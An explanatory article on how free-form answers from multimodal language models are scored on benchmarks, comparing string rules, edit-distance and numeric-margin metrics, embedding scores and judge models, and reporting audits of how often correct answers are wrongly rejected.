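# Scoring free-form answers from multimodal language models

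## What is measured when a free-form answer is scored

Multimodal language models take images, video or sound as well as text, and answer in text. Researchers compare them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with stored answers, called reference answers. A reference answer is usually a word, a number or a name, but models often reply with a sentence or several paragraphs. Such a reply is a free-form answer, which the model writes in its own words instead of choosing from listed options. A scorer is any procedure that turns a free-form answer into a score, from a three-line string rule to another language model. Most scorers give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and people quote the average over all questions when they rank models.

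In a hypothetical test, five models receive a photograph of a large black dog standing in water and the question "What animal is this?" The reference answer is "Newfoundland dog". The example is based on one in *Open-ended VQA benchmarking of Vision-Language models by exploiting Classification datasets* (Ging, Bravo and Brox, 2024). Two simple rules can grade the models' answers. Exact match accepts an answer only if it equals the reference after light clean-up of case and punctuation. Containment accepts an answer if the reference string appears anywhere in it.

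| Answer | Correct? | In the expected form? | As specific as the reference? | Exact match | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newfoundland dog | yes | yes | yes | accepts | accepts |
| a Newfie | yes | no, a nickname | yes | rejects | rejects |
| The animal in the photo is a Newfoundland dog. | yes | no, a sentence | yes | rejects | accepts |
| dog | yes | yes | no | rejects | rejects |
| Saint Bernard | no | yes | yes | rejects | rejects |

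These same five answers score 20% under exact match and 40% under containment. A person who wants the breed would give them 60%, and a person who would accept any true answer would give them 80%.

A correct answer can be marked wrong because of something as small as a space. In *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?*, Ye, Niu and colleagues (2026) describe a photograph of a jet and a question about which airline it belongs to. The model answered "Air France", but the benchmark had stored "Airfrance", so the official rule marked the answer wrong. They treat an official score as depending on both whether the answer is acceptable in meaning and whether it fits the form the scorer requires. A model can therefore gain points by interpreting images better or by wording its answers more like the references, and the score alone is not enough to tell which happened.

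A third quantity is how specific an answer is, and a model can do well on correctness while doing poorly on specificity. *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification* (Angheben, Berasi and colleagues, 2026) asked Qwen2.5VL-7B, an open multimodal model, to name flowers, dishes and pets, and used a language model to sort the answers by specificity. It found that 15.4% of the answers were wrong, 39.5% were at least as specific as the reference, and nearly all the rest were correct but too general, such as "dog" for a Samoyed. Adding "Be specific" to the prompt raised the specific share to 51.2% and the wrong share to 16.8%. Correctness and specificity therefore trade off to some extent, and benchmark designers have to decide how to weigh them. *VISTAQA* (2026) instructs its scorer to reject answers that are "overly vague". The test in *C³PO* (2026), a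 benchmark that mixes several kinds of input, is whether the answer picks out the same thing as the reference in the context of the question, so "dog" might pass if the picture shows only one animal.

### Four steps from a response to a score

Every scoring procedure prompts the model for an answer, extracts the final answer from the response, compares it with a reference or written criteria, and averages the results. Some benchmarks combine two of these steps, but an error in any of the four changes the final score.

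The wording of the prompt can change the score. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, asked their model LLaVA the colour of a man's shirt and got "The man is wearing a yellow shirt." When they added an instruction to use a single word or phrase, they got "Yellow." Exact match accepts only the second answer. Ye and colleagues measured how much such differences can affect scores. On TextVQA, a benchmark of questions about writing in photographs, Qwen2.5-VL scored 25.8% when the prompt asked it to "provide a brief, exact answer" and 89.2% when the prompt asked for "only the final short answer". They attribute the low score to wordy output. This was their extreme case. Across seven harmless rewordings, the verdict flipped on an average of 6.7% of TextVQA questions for Gemma3 and 3.7% for InternVL3. Ji, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Flexible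 Evaluation for Generative Visual Question Answering*, object that requiring one-word answers is unfair to models that follow instructions poorly or tend to write long sentences, since neither trait is a failure to understand the picture.

Extraction matters when a model reasons at length before answering. The rules in *ASTERISM* (2026), a benchmark of questions about several images, take the last explicit answer in the response without consulting the reference. On 600 outputs of one reasoning model, an annotator who could not see the rules' decisions agreed with 599 of them. Less careful rules can misread correct answers. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025), on text-only mathematics in several languages, examines a widely available script that treats a full stop as a decimal point. German uses the full stop to separate thousands, so the script may read a correct "1.500", meaning fifteen hundred,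 as one and a half.

Scorers usually count a response as wrong if they can't extract an answer from it. *VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese multiple-choice benchmark, reports that its rules found a valid option in an average of 99.33% of responses from proprietary models and 95.07% from open models, and concludes that formatting is not a meaningful source of failures. That conclusion is fair for the averages but hard to accept for Llama-4-Maverick, where the rules found an option in only 77.14% of responses. The model therefore can't score above 77.14%, however well it reads the images. If it chose the right option 80% of the time, regardless of whether the rules could extract it, it would score about 62%.

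At the comparison step, *C³PO* follows a common current practice of trying exact match first and sending the answers that fail to a judge (a language model used as a scorer). *See2Think* (2026) sends answers with a fixed structure to exact match and free-form ones to a judge. Matching rules can reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. Exact match rejects "rectangular" when the reference is "rectangle", and Mañas, Krojer and Agrawal (2023) collected this and many similar cases in *Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models*. Containment, which checks only that the reference appears somewhere in the answer, accepts "Newfoundland dog or Saint Bernard" when the reference is just one of those breeds. In a benchmark of 1,000 questions, each such mistake shifts the score by a tenth of a percentage point.

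An average score also depends on what the evaluator divides by and which questions are included, and the score alone doesn't show either choice. Suppose a model answers 72 of 100 questions correctly, and on 10 others the connection to its server fails. The score is 72% if the failures count as wrong, as they do in *VISTA-Bench* (2026), and 80% if the evaluator drops them. Ye and colleagues sorted questions by the kind of answer they call for, and the mix differs between benchmarks. In the machine-written half of ChartQA, a benchmark about charts, 86.4% of answers are numbers, dates or yes/no, which leave little room for rewording. In TextVQA, 47.4% are names or phrases read off the image, which can take many forms. An 85% on one and an 85% on the other are therefore not directly comparable.

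### Why exact match used to work

Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, introduced the task of answering free-form questions about images, and they designed it so that answers would be easy to compare as strings. They asked the people who supplied the reference answers for "a brief phrase and not a complete sentence", and 89.32% of the answers on real photographs were a single word. Their own system chose from a fixed list of the 1,000 most frequent answers, which covered 82.67% of all answers people had given. The approach lasted because the answers repeat so often. In VQA v2, the successor dataset, Ji and colleagues found that the 2,000 most common training answers cover about 94% of the validation questions.

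A system that chooses from a fixed list can never give an answer outside that list, but it can hardly get the form wrong, since an annotator once typed every string on it. When exact match rejected its output, the output was usually wrong in substance too, but not always. Agrawal and colleagues already noted that people who agree may write "happy" and "joyful", and that the right level of detail varies from question to question.

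This arrangement stopped working when models began to write their own sentences. On the VQA v2 validation questions, Ging and colleagues scored LLaVA at 0.00% by exact match and 55.66% by containment. BLIP-2, which tends to answer in a few words, scored 63.13% and 64.80%. LLaVA therefore trails BLIP-2 by about 63 points under exact match and about nine under containment.

Researchers could change the model or the scorer. Liu and colleagues changed the model by training it on questions that included an instruction to answer in a single word or phrase. Mañas and colleagues object to such adjustments because they are needed only to suit a flawed metric, which should not shape how people build models. Their objection is strong when the aim is to measure understanding, but a developer whose product needs one-word output might reasonably want the form of an answer to affect its score.

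A scorer can compare meanings instead of letters by using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a text, computed so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. Closeness is usually measured by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products divided by the product of their lengths. Vectors that point in the same direction have a cosine of 1. For the invented embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the sum is 24, each length is 5, and the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. Ging and colleagues found that an embedding comparison accepted "a mountain lion" for the label "cougar", the same animal, where exact match and containment both failed.

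Two responses can be close in meaning and still give different answers. In 2015, Agrawal and colleagues rejected an early embedding method because it groups words such as "left" and "right" together. Mañas and colleagues raised the same objection to newer methods in 2023, adding the example of "there is a dog" and "there is no dog", and found that embedding scores agreed with human judgments less well than the old string rule did. Ji and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Answers to the same question share most of their content, so a right answer may differ from a wrong one by a single word, while a measure of overall similarity depends mainly on the rest.

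### Measuring the scorer's own errors

A false rejection is a correct answer that the scorer marks wrong, like "a Newfie" under exact match. A false acceptance is a wrong answer that it marks correct. To count either, evaluators need people to judge a sample of answers, and they treat those judgments as the truth.

A scorer's sensitivity is the share of correct answers that it accepts, and its specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Specificity in this sense is unrelated to how specific an answer is. Both rates depend on which answers the evaluator counts as correct. If "dog" counts as correct in the example above, exact match has a sensitivity of 1/4 and containment has a sensitivity of 2/4. If "dog" counts as wrong, these sensitivities become 1/3 and 2/3.

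Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how the two rates shape the reported score:

expected score = accuracy × sensitivity + (1 − accuracy) × (1 − specificity)

The first term is the share of answers that are correct and accepted, and the second is the share that are wrong but accepted. A scorer that accepts everything has sensitivity 1 and specificity 0, and gives every model a score of 100%. Lee and colleagues also consider a scorer with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7, which gives 60% to a model whose true accuracy is 50% and 84% to one whose true accuracy is 90%. It overstates the accuracy of weak models and understates that of strong ones, so the 40-point gap between these two models shrinks to 24 points. At a true accuracy of 75%, the two kinds of error cancel and the score is correct.

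The models keep their order in that example only because the scorer treats both alike. Suppose instead that model A answers 70% of questions correctly and writes sentences, while model B answers 60% correctly and writes single words. If the scorer accepts 60% of A's correct answers, 95% of B's, and no wrong answers, it reports 42% for A and 57% for B. Such reversals happen in practice, at least between close competitors. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had a judge grade two models on mathematics questions from the text-only benchmark MMLU-Pro. The judge's raw verdicts put one model 4.6 points behind when it was actually 0.3 points ahead.

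Many papers report a single figure for how well a scorer agrees with people. The plain percentage of matching verdicts can mislead badly. If 80 of 100 answers are correct and a scorer accepts everything, it agrees with people on 80% of answers without having examined any of them. Cohen's kappa, which *Judging the Judges* (2024) traces to a 1960 paper by Cohen, removes the agreement that chance would produce:

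kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the product of the two raters' acceptance rates plus the product of their rejection rates. Here it is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, the same as the observed agreement, so kappa is 0. A scorer that accepts 70 of the 80 correct answers and 10 of the 20 wrong ones also agrees with people on 80 answers, but its chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so its kappa is 0.12/0.32, or about 0.38.

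The problem also occurs with real scorers. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) compares three language models that attached treatment labels to the same set of answers. For one label, the models agreed most of the time because all three almost always chose "False", but kappa was still low. Kappa averaged 0.118 across all labels and pairs of models, while the customary minimum for human annotators is 0.60 (0.80 in some textbooks). The judge that Ye and colleagues used to re-examine rejected answers had a kappa of 0.917 against the majority verdict of human reviewers.

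Even a high kappa does not show whether a scorer's errors are mostly false rejections or false acceptances. Suppose 50 of 100 answers are correct. One scorer rejects 10 of the correct answers, another accepts 10 of the incorrect ones, and neither makes any other mistakes. Both agree with people on 90 answers and have a kappa of 0.8, but the model's score is 40% with the first scorer and 60% with the second.

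## Rules that compare strings and numbers

Exact match wrongly rejects answers for predictable reasons, and most string rules in use today began as fixes for one of them. People word the same answer differently, text-recognition software misreads a letter, a bar on a chart is hard to read to the last digit, and models wrap their answers in sentences. Each fix reduces one kind of false rejection but also accepts wrong answers that exact match would have rejected.

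### Agreement with ten annotators

VQA accuracy, the rule that Agrawal and colleagues published with their dataset in 2015, allows for differences in wording by comparing a model's answer with ten people's answers to the same question. The model's answer scores min(matches/3, 1), where "matches" is the number of people who gave exactly that answer.

Many papers print this formula, *StaR-KVQA* (2025) among the recent ones, but the official score is slightly different. Agrawal and colleagues also scored people on the same questions, and an annotator has only nine others to agree with. To put machines on the same footing, they average the formula over all ten ways of leaving one annotator out. Suppose that m annotators gave the model's answer, and m is at most 3. In m of the ten cases the omitted person is one of them, which leaves m − 1 matches. In the other 10 − m cases all m matches remain.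 The average is

[m × (m − 1)/3 + (10 − m) × m/3] / 10 = 9m/30 = 0.3m

With four or more matches, at least three remain whichever answer is omitted, so the score is 1. The rule is therefore min(1, 0.3 × matches), the form Ging and colleagues use. It gives 0.6 for two matches and 0.9 for three, where the simpler formula would give 0.67 and 1.

The model's answer and the reference answer both need cleaning before they are compared. VQA's *Results Format Overview* lists the steps: lower-case everything, drop full stops except decimal points, turn number words into digits, remove "a", "an" and "the", restore missing apostrophes, and replace most other punctuation with spaces. Apostrophes stay because removing them would turn "girl's" into "girls", and colons stay because they often appear in times of day. These steps leave plurals and synonyms unchanged.

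Scoring code can depart from the listed rules. *vqa utils*, an evaluation script on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, converts number words to digits and removes articles in the model's answer. In the reference answers, it cleans only punctuation, and only when the annotators disagreed. If the reference answer is "two" and the model answers "two", the script changes the model's answer to "2" and marks it wrong, unless someone converted the reference beforehand.

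The larger problem is that the rule counts votes for each answer without checking whether the answers are compatible. The survey *Visual Question Answering* (2016) found that for more than 13% of yes/no questions, more than three annotators answered "yes" and more than three answered "no", so either answer earns full marks. A program that answers "yes" to every yes/no question scores 71%, although "yes" is the majority answer to only 58% of them. Popular answers can also be nonsense. Asked "Why would you say this woman is strong?", five of the ten annotators typed "yes", which scores 1, while only one typed the sensible answer, "headstand", which scores 0.3.

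Open questions have the opposite problem, because even the best answer can score low when annotators disagree. Ten people gave nine different answers to "Where is the dog?", and the best answer, "on floor", scores only 0.6 because just two of them gave it. For over 59% of "why" questions, no three annotators gave the same answer. People score only 83.3% on the dataset as a whole. A model that has learned which wording annotators prefer can beat that figure without interpreting the images any better than people do.

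### Edit distance

ANLS (average normalised Levenshtein similarity) allows for misread letters. *Scene Text Visual Question Answering* (2019) introduced it alongside ST-VQA, a benchmark of 31,791 questions about writing in photographs. Under exact match, a system that found the right sign but misread one letter would score zero.

The Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, between two strings is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Dividing it by the length of the longer string gives a normalised distance between 0 and 1. Then

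score = 1 − normalised distance, if the normalised distance is below 0.5
score = 0, otherwise

If a question has several references, the best score counts, and the benchmark reports the mean over all questions. *InfographicVQA* (2021) specifies that evaluators lower-case both strings before comparing them. The cut-off exists because an answer with half its characters wrong is probably different text rather than a misreading of the right text.

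The rule works well for the jet photograph. "Air france" and "airfrance" differ by one space, and the longer string has ten characters, so the score is 0.9. But the rule can also score a wrong answer higher than a correct one. If the reference is "42" and the model replies "the answer is 42", reaching the reference means deleting 14 of 16 characters, so the normalised distance is 0.875 and the score is 0. If the reference is "1946" and the model replies "1945", one character in four is wrong, so the score is 0.75.

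The choice of scoring rule changed rankings from the beginning. In the ST-VQA task that supplied 100 candidate words per image, a plain text recogniser that ignored the question beat a question-answering network with added text features on ANLS (0.145 to 0.135) but lost to it on exact match (8.89% to 10.46%). The paper attributes the recogniser's better ANLS ranking to near misses, such as "kin" for "kia" and "zbongard" for "bongard".

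A small misreading is harmless in a brand name but serious in a quantity. Nourbakhsh, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *Where is this coming from?*, give an example from a scanned page on infant formula, where the reference answer is "up to 12 milligrams". Under edit distance, the misreading "up to 1z milligrams" scores 0.95, while the correct "up to 12 mgs" scores about 0.6. Their own metric keeps edit distance for words but requires numbers to match exactly, apart from changes of scale such as thousands. It also gives credit for an answer that is in the right place in the document. When they applied it to the leading entries on DocVQA, a benchmark of scanned documents, all but the human baseline and Qwen2-VL changed rank. But location makes up three quarters of the score in the setting they mostly use, so "up to 1z milligrams" still earns 0.75, which seems too generous for an unusable quantity.

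Even the cut-off varies between versions. ST-VQA gives 0 when the normalised distance is exactly 0.5, whereas *Document Understanding Dataset and Evaluation (DUDE)* (2023) gives 0.5. A two-digit number with one wrong digit, such as "16" for "12", therefore scores 0 under ST-VQA's rule and 0.5 under DUDE's.

Some document tasks ask for more than one string, such as every item on an invoice. Peer, Schöpf and colleagues (2024), in *ANLS*, extend the score to lists, to sets of named fields and to questions that have no answer. Their metric, ANLS* (with an asterisk), pairs fields by name and pairs list items in whatever order gives the highest total. For a flat list or set of fields it comes to

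ANLS* = total similarity of the pairs / (pairs + missing parts + invented parts)

A model that returns one of two items scores 1/2, and a model that returns two correct fields plus an invented one scores 2/3. On a single string, the score equals ordinary ANLS and has the same weaknesses. For example, an answer of 0.199999999 scores 0 against a reference of 0.2 because the rule compares digits as characters.

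The survey *Scaling Beyond Context* (2025) describes another variant, PNLS, for wordy answers. PNLS finds the stretch of the answer that best fits the reference and measures the edit distance on that stretch alone. If the reference is "42", both "The answer is 42" and "anything but 42" score 1, although the second is wrong. Plain ANLS is still common. *ViInfographicVQA* (2025), a benchmark of Vietnamese infographics, uses it to credit near-matches "while penalizing semantically incorrect answers". ANLS does penalize a wrong name, but it often fails to penalize a wrong number.

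### A margin for numbers

A chart seldom prints every value, and a careful reader may have to estimate the height of a bar. *ChartQA* (2022) accepts any number within 5% of the reference, and it requires an exact match for everything that isn't a number. It took this rule, relaxed accuracy, from the earlier benchmark PlotQA, to allow for small errors by software that extracts data from the chart:

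|answer − reference| / |reference| ≤ 0.05

The margin grows with the size of the reference. For a count of 3 it is 0.15, so only 3 passes. For a count of 20 it is 1, so 19 and 21 also pass. For the year 2006 it is 100.3, so the rule accepts every year from 1906 to 2106, including 1990, which is off by only 0.8%. A reference of 0 would make the formula divide by zero. *Structure-Token Evidence-Anchored Reasoning for Scientific Chart Understanding* (2026) avoids this by putting a tiny constant in the denominator, so in effect only 0 itself passes.

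The flaw with years still affects current scores on some benchmarks but not others. Recent papers that report ChartQA, including *Structure-Token Evidence-Anchored Reasoning* and *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models* (2025), give the 5% formula with no exception for years. *ChartQAPro* (2025), which presents a harder set of chart questions, requires years to match exactly. *Describe Anything Model for Visual Question Answering on Text-rich Images* (2025) reports both benchmarks and applies each benchmark's own rule, so "relaxed accuracy" has two meanings within the same paper.

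The full ChartQAPro rule combines several of the methods above. Multiple-choice, true/false and year answers need an exact match, other numbers get the 5% margin, text gets an ANLS score, and a list gets the average score of its items. *SketchVL* (2026) uses a judge to score answers on the same benchmark. The judge is prompted to apply the same rules to years and other numbers, but to assess text by meaning and accept a list only if every item is correct. A model that gets one of two list items right therefore scores 0.5 under the original rule and 0 under SketchVL's.

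*EvoChart* (2024), which criticises ChartQA for treating 1995 and 2008 as equivalent, sets the margin question by question. An answer must be exact if the chart prints the value and within 5% if the reader has to estimate it. This is the most defensible of the chart rules, since it allows error only where the chart cannot be read exactly, but someone has to label every question. *Can Pre-trained Vision and Language Models Answer Visual Information-Seeking Questions?* (2023), which asks for facts about things in pictures, allows one year either way for dates, because historians often only estimate them, and 10% for numbers.

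The 5% margin is a convention. *ChartAgent* (2025) names about ten chart benchmarks and models that use it, and reports that its own system stayed ahead of the others at every margin it tried. *PlotPick* (2026) compared general multimodal models with DePlot, a model specialised in turning charts into tables, and found that the ranking on PlotQA changed with the margin. At 1%, Gemini 3 Flash tied with DePlot at 82.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 trailed DePlot by 8.1 points. At 10%, both were ahead of DePlot. On ChartX, the other dataset, most comparisons came out the same way at every margin. *PlotPick* acknowledges that its researchers settled on 5% after seeing results.

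### Looking for the reference inside the answer

Containment can credit a correct answer inside a longer sentence, where exact match and ANLS fail. Ging and colleagues credit the rule to a 2023 paper by Xu and colleagues. OCRBench, a test of text recognition, uses containment with a list of acceptable answers. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models* gives the formula, in which the output needs to contain only one of them.

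The rule ignores everything in the response except the matching text, so it accepts responses that negate the reference or list several alternatives. "There is no dog" passes when the reference is "dog", and "3, 4 or 5" passes if any of the three numbers is right. Short references can also match parts of longer words and numbers, such as "can" in "candle", "no" in "snow" and "7" in "17".

*TABVERSE* (2026), a benchmark of questions about tables, guards against these accidents by requiring the reference to appear as a complete span, which rules out "candle" and "17". But if the reference is "can" and the picture shows a drink can, the wrong answer "trash can" still passes because it contains "can" as a whole word. Answers that negate the reference or list several candidates also still pass. *TABVERSE* reports this relaxed score next to plain exact match, so readers can at least see how much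 the two differ.

The next table puts six answers through four rules. Relaxed accuracy here treats an answer as a number only if it contains nothing else.

| Reference | Answer | Correct? | Exact match | ANLS | Relaxed accuracy | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| airfrance | air france | yes | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 42 | the answer is 42 | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1946 | 1945 | no | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 |
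| 2006 | 1990 | no | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| dog | there is no dog | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| can | trash can | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In these six rows, exact match accepts no wrong answers but rejects both correct ones. How often that happens on real benchmarks has to be measured, but the incentives follow from the rules. ANLS lowers the score for every extra character, whereas containment never penalizes extra words, so a model that listed every breed of dog would get 100% on a test of dog breeds.

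Evaluators can lengthen the list of acceptable strings. Ging and colleagues add synonyms to both exact match and containment, and accept an answer that matches any of them. "A Newfie" passes if the list includes "newfie". Under containment, though, each added string could also match by accident.

A list of keywords can also give partial credit when an answer has several parts. *TABVERSE* reports the share of reference fields that appear anywhere in the output, and separately the share that appear in the right position. If the reference is "Paris | 2019 | 42" and the model writes "2019 | Paris | 42", the output scores 3/3 on the first measure and 1/3 on the second. A large gap between the two shows that the model found the right values but put them in the wrong order.

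### Word overlap and similarity of meaning

An answer may share most of its words with a reference without containing the reference as a continuous string. To give such answers credit, researchers borrowed scores from machine translation and image captioning. The simplest is F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where precision (P) is the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference and recall (R) is the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer.

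Word-overlap F1 can give a wrong answer more than twice the score of a correct one. If the reference is "the man on the left", the wrong answer "the man on the right" shares four of its five words with the reference, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.8. The correct answer "left" has a precision of 1 but a recall of only 1/5, so its F1 is 0.33.

METEOR, which dates from 2005, also matches words that share a stem or a meaning, and it gives far more weight to recall. It lowers the score when the matching words are scattered, by counting the chunks, or unbroken runs, that they form. In its original version,

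METEOR = 10PR/(R + 9P) × (1 − 0.5 × (chunks/matches)³)

"The man on the right" scores 0.79 and "left" scores 0.11. Even a perfect one-word answer scores only 0.5 under the formula, because a single match always forms a single chunk.

CIDEr, a captioning score, counts phrases of one to four words and gives more weight to phrases that are rare in the dataset. It then takes the cosine between the answer's weighted counts and those of each reference, and averages over the references and the four phrase lengths. A one-word answer has no phrases of two or more words, so three of the four terms in the average are zero. Agrawal and colleagues left out BLEU and ROUGE, two translation and summarisation scores, for much the same reason, since both amount to exact match on single words.

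BERTScore matches words by similarity instead of requiring identical words. A language model turns each word into an embedding that depends on the words around it. BERTScore pairs each word of the answer with the reference word whose embedding has the highest cosine with its own, and averages these cosines to get precision. It does the same for each word of the reference to get recall, then combines the two as F1. S-BERTScore computes one embedding for each whole text and takes the cosine between them.

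BERTScore treats "the man on the left" and "the man on the right" as nearly the same answer. Four of the five words are identical, and if their embeddings match perfectly, the score is at least 0.8 even if the embeddings of "left" and "right" have nothing in common. Those two embeddings are in fact similar, because models learn embeddings from the contexts in which words appear, and "left" and "right" appear in similar contexts. If the cosine similarity between them were 0.9, the score would be (4 + 0.9)/5, or 0.98.

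WUPS, an older measure that doesn't use embeddings, also scores opposites too highly. It scores two words by how close they are in a tree of word meanings. According to *Visual Question Answering*, it gives "black" 0.91 when the answer is "white", and "bird" 0.88 when the answer is "bald eagle". The standard version multiplies every score below 0.9 by 0.1 to reduce the credit given to unrelated words. This lowers the score for "bird", which is true, to 0.088 but leaves the score for "black", which is wrong, at 0.91.

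Mañas and colleagues found that embedding scores agree with people less well than VQA accuracy does, using answers from four models to about 22,000 questions. Five people marked each answer as correct or incorrect, and the researchers computed Spearman's rank correlation between these judgments and each metric's scores, with 100 meaning that the metric ranks the answers in the same order as people do. CIDEr and a version of VQA accuracy that uses edit distance instead of exact match both reached 63.9. Ordinary VQA accuracy reached 60.1, METEOR 58.7, S-BERTScore 56.6 and BERTScore 31.5. BERTScore's lowest result was 11.7, for the model BLIP-2's answers to a dataset with only one reference per question.

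Allowing a few mismatched characters helped a little. Ging and colleagues found that overlap and embedding scores did no better than simple text comparison when the reference answers were very short. The two embedding methods date from 2019 and 2020, and newer embeddings may well do better, particularly at picking the nearest label from a fixed list.

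## How many correct answers string rules reject

Of the about 22,000 answers in Mañas and colleagues' set, 3,601 (16.33%) scored only 0 or 0.3 under VQA accuracy although at least four of five people accepted them. Going by the average marks people gave, VQA accuracy rejected roughly a quarter of the answers they accepted. The opposite error was much rarer, with 379 answers (1.72%) scoring above 0.5 although at most one of the five people accepted them.

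To see why the rule rejected so many, the researchers sorted 400 of these answers by hand, 100 for each of four model-dataset pairs. Some answers fit several categories, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Reason for the mismatch | Example | Share of the 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Several valid answers | "balance" and "pushing", for what some sticks are for | 34.25% |
| Too much or too little detail, or extra words | "on the right" and "right" | 27.75% |
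| Synonyms | "no entry" and "do not enter" | 21.0% |
| Broad or faulty question, or a generic answer | "many", for how many sheep there are | 18.0% |
| The human verdict was wrong | | 8.25% |
| Same stem, or different formatting | "rectangular" and "rectangle" | 5.75% |
| Broader or narrower category | "vegetables" and "carrots" | 5.0% |
| The model answered "unknown" | | 3.75% |
| Question fits several objects | "billboard" and "street sign" | 2.0% |

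These percentages are shares of the answers that string rules rejected but people accepted. If the 400 sorted cases are typical of the 3,601, the largest category accounts for about 5.6% of all answers (34.25% of 16.33%). The true rate of false rejection is a little below 16.33%, because people were wrong to accept the answer in 8.25% of the sorted cases.

Better string clean-up would make string rules accept few of these answers. It could handle most differences in word endings and formatting, and some extra words. But "pushing" and "balance" have unrelated spellings, so a string rule can accept both only if an annotator typed both.

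The problem is worse when a benchmark stores a single reference answer. *Encyclopedic VQA* (2023), which asks for detailed facts about things in pictures, found that exact match agreed with human judgments on only 68% of answers, even with a looser rule for numbers, and that every disagreement was a correct answer marked wrong.

False rejections can also change which model scores higher. Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues (2022), in *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering*, tested two versions of ViLBERT, one that picks from a fixed list of answers and one that writes its own. The fixed-list version usually scored higher under string matching, but when people did the scoring, the version that writes its own answers scored higher on every test set.

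### An audit of 37,000 rejected answers

The largest count of false rejections comes from an audit that Ye and colleagues published in July 2026. Four open models (InternVL3-8B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Gemma3-12B and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision) answered about 41,700 questions from six benchmarks, counting the two halves of ChartQA separately. Two closed models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered samples of 200 or 500 questions per benchmark. The researchers sent all 37,033 answers that the official rules had marked wrong to a judge model, DeepSeek-Chat, along with the question and the reference answers but not the image. The judge decided that 31.5% of these answers meant the same as a reference answer.

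Adding the accepted answers back gives a corrected score for each benchmark:

| Benchmark | Mean correction, open models | Mean correction, closed models | Share of official errors accepted, open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST-VQA | +9.2 points | +8.7 points | 28.5–47.7% |
| TextVQA | +4.9 | +5.0 | 21.2–32.2% |
| DocVQA | +2.4 | +3.5 | 18.9–46.1% |
| InfographicVQA | +2.5 | +3.2 | 7.2–9.2% |
| ChartQA, human-written | +2.8 | +1.8 | 6.6–14.1% |
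| ChartQA, machine-written | +0.2 | +2.2 | 0.0–4.1% |

The overall figure of 31.5% mostly reflects ST-VQA, which supplied about 70% of the audited answers. On the other five benchmarks combined, the judge accepted about 18% of the open models' answers that string rules had marked wrong.

To test the judge, human reviewers checked 570 of the audited answers. They agreed with 97.6% of the judge's acceptances (its precision), and the judge accepted 95.5% of the answers they considered correct (its recall). Kappa was 0.917. Errors of this size would move the ST-VQA correction by only a few tenths of a point. The check mattered because *MemLens* (2026), a benchmark of long-term memory, found its own judge too lenient on answers of one to three words, and most ST-VQA references are that short.

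A second text-only judge, from the company Moonshot, re-examined the whole set and accepted 33.7%. The two judges disagreed on about one answer in ten (kappa 0.760), but their acceptance rates across the six benchmarks were almost perfectly correlated (0.999). The differences between benchmarks therefore don't depend on the choice of judge, though the verdict on any particular answer is less certain.

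A correction that raised every model's score equally would leave the gaps between models unchanged, so its effect on the gaps depends on how much it varies from model to model. Ye and colleagues argue that small gaps lose their meaning because the average correction on ST-VQA, TextVQA and DocVQA is larger than the smallest gap between neighbouring models, but that is the wrong comparison because it leaves out this variation. On ST-VQA, the correction ranges from 7.5 points for InternVL3 to 10.8 for Gemma3, and it widens Gemma3's lead over Llama-3.2 from 1.4 points to 3.7. The order of the open models changes only on TextVQA and DocVQA, where one pair of neighbours swaps places on each.

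The audit's most striking figure, that the judge accepted 77.8% of GPT-5.4's official errors on DocVQA, is based on only nine errors, of which the judge accepted seven. GPT-5.4 answered only 200 DocVQA questions and got 95.5% of them right. By a standard calculation, the true share could be anywhere from about 45% to 94%. The two closed models' results on machine-written ChartQA questions look much worse than the open models' results, but they are based on only 30 errors in total.

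Still, there is good reason to expect false rejections to make up a high share of the answers marked wrong for strong models. Suppose a rule wrongly rejects 3% of a model's answers, however good the model is. If the model actually gets another 20% of the questions wrong, false rejections make up 3/23, or 13%, of the answers marked wrong. If it gets only another 1% wrong, they make up 3/4. Researchers who read these answers to learn what a strong model can't do may mostly be looking at scoring mistakes.

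### The rule behind the ST-VQA figure

The audit's largest correction, on ST-VQA, depends on which metric counts as "official". The benchmark's own metric, ANLS, gives the answer "Air France" a score of 0.9, but Ye and colleagues report it as wrong. They name ANLS as the metric for DocVQA and InfographicVQA but not for ST-VQA, so their ST-VQA scores almost certainly use exact match. Even on those two benchmarks, their totals add up only if every answer counts as fully right or wrong, whereas ANLS gives partial credit.

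ST-VQA has been scored with both ANLS and exact-match accuracy from the start. In *ICDAR 2019 Competition on Scene Text Visual Question Answering* (Biten, Tito and colleagues, 2019), the winning entry in the task that supplied no word list scored 0.282 on ANLS and 18.13% on exact match, a gap of about 10 points on a 100-point scale. The best model in *Spatially Aware Multimodal Transformers for TextVQA* (2020) scored 0.512 on ANLS and 42.23% on exact match, a gap of about 9 points. Three models in *Towards Escaping from Language Bias and OCR Error* (2022) have gaps of 9 to 10 points.

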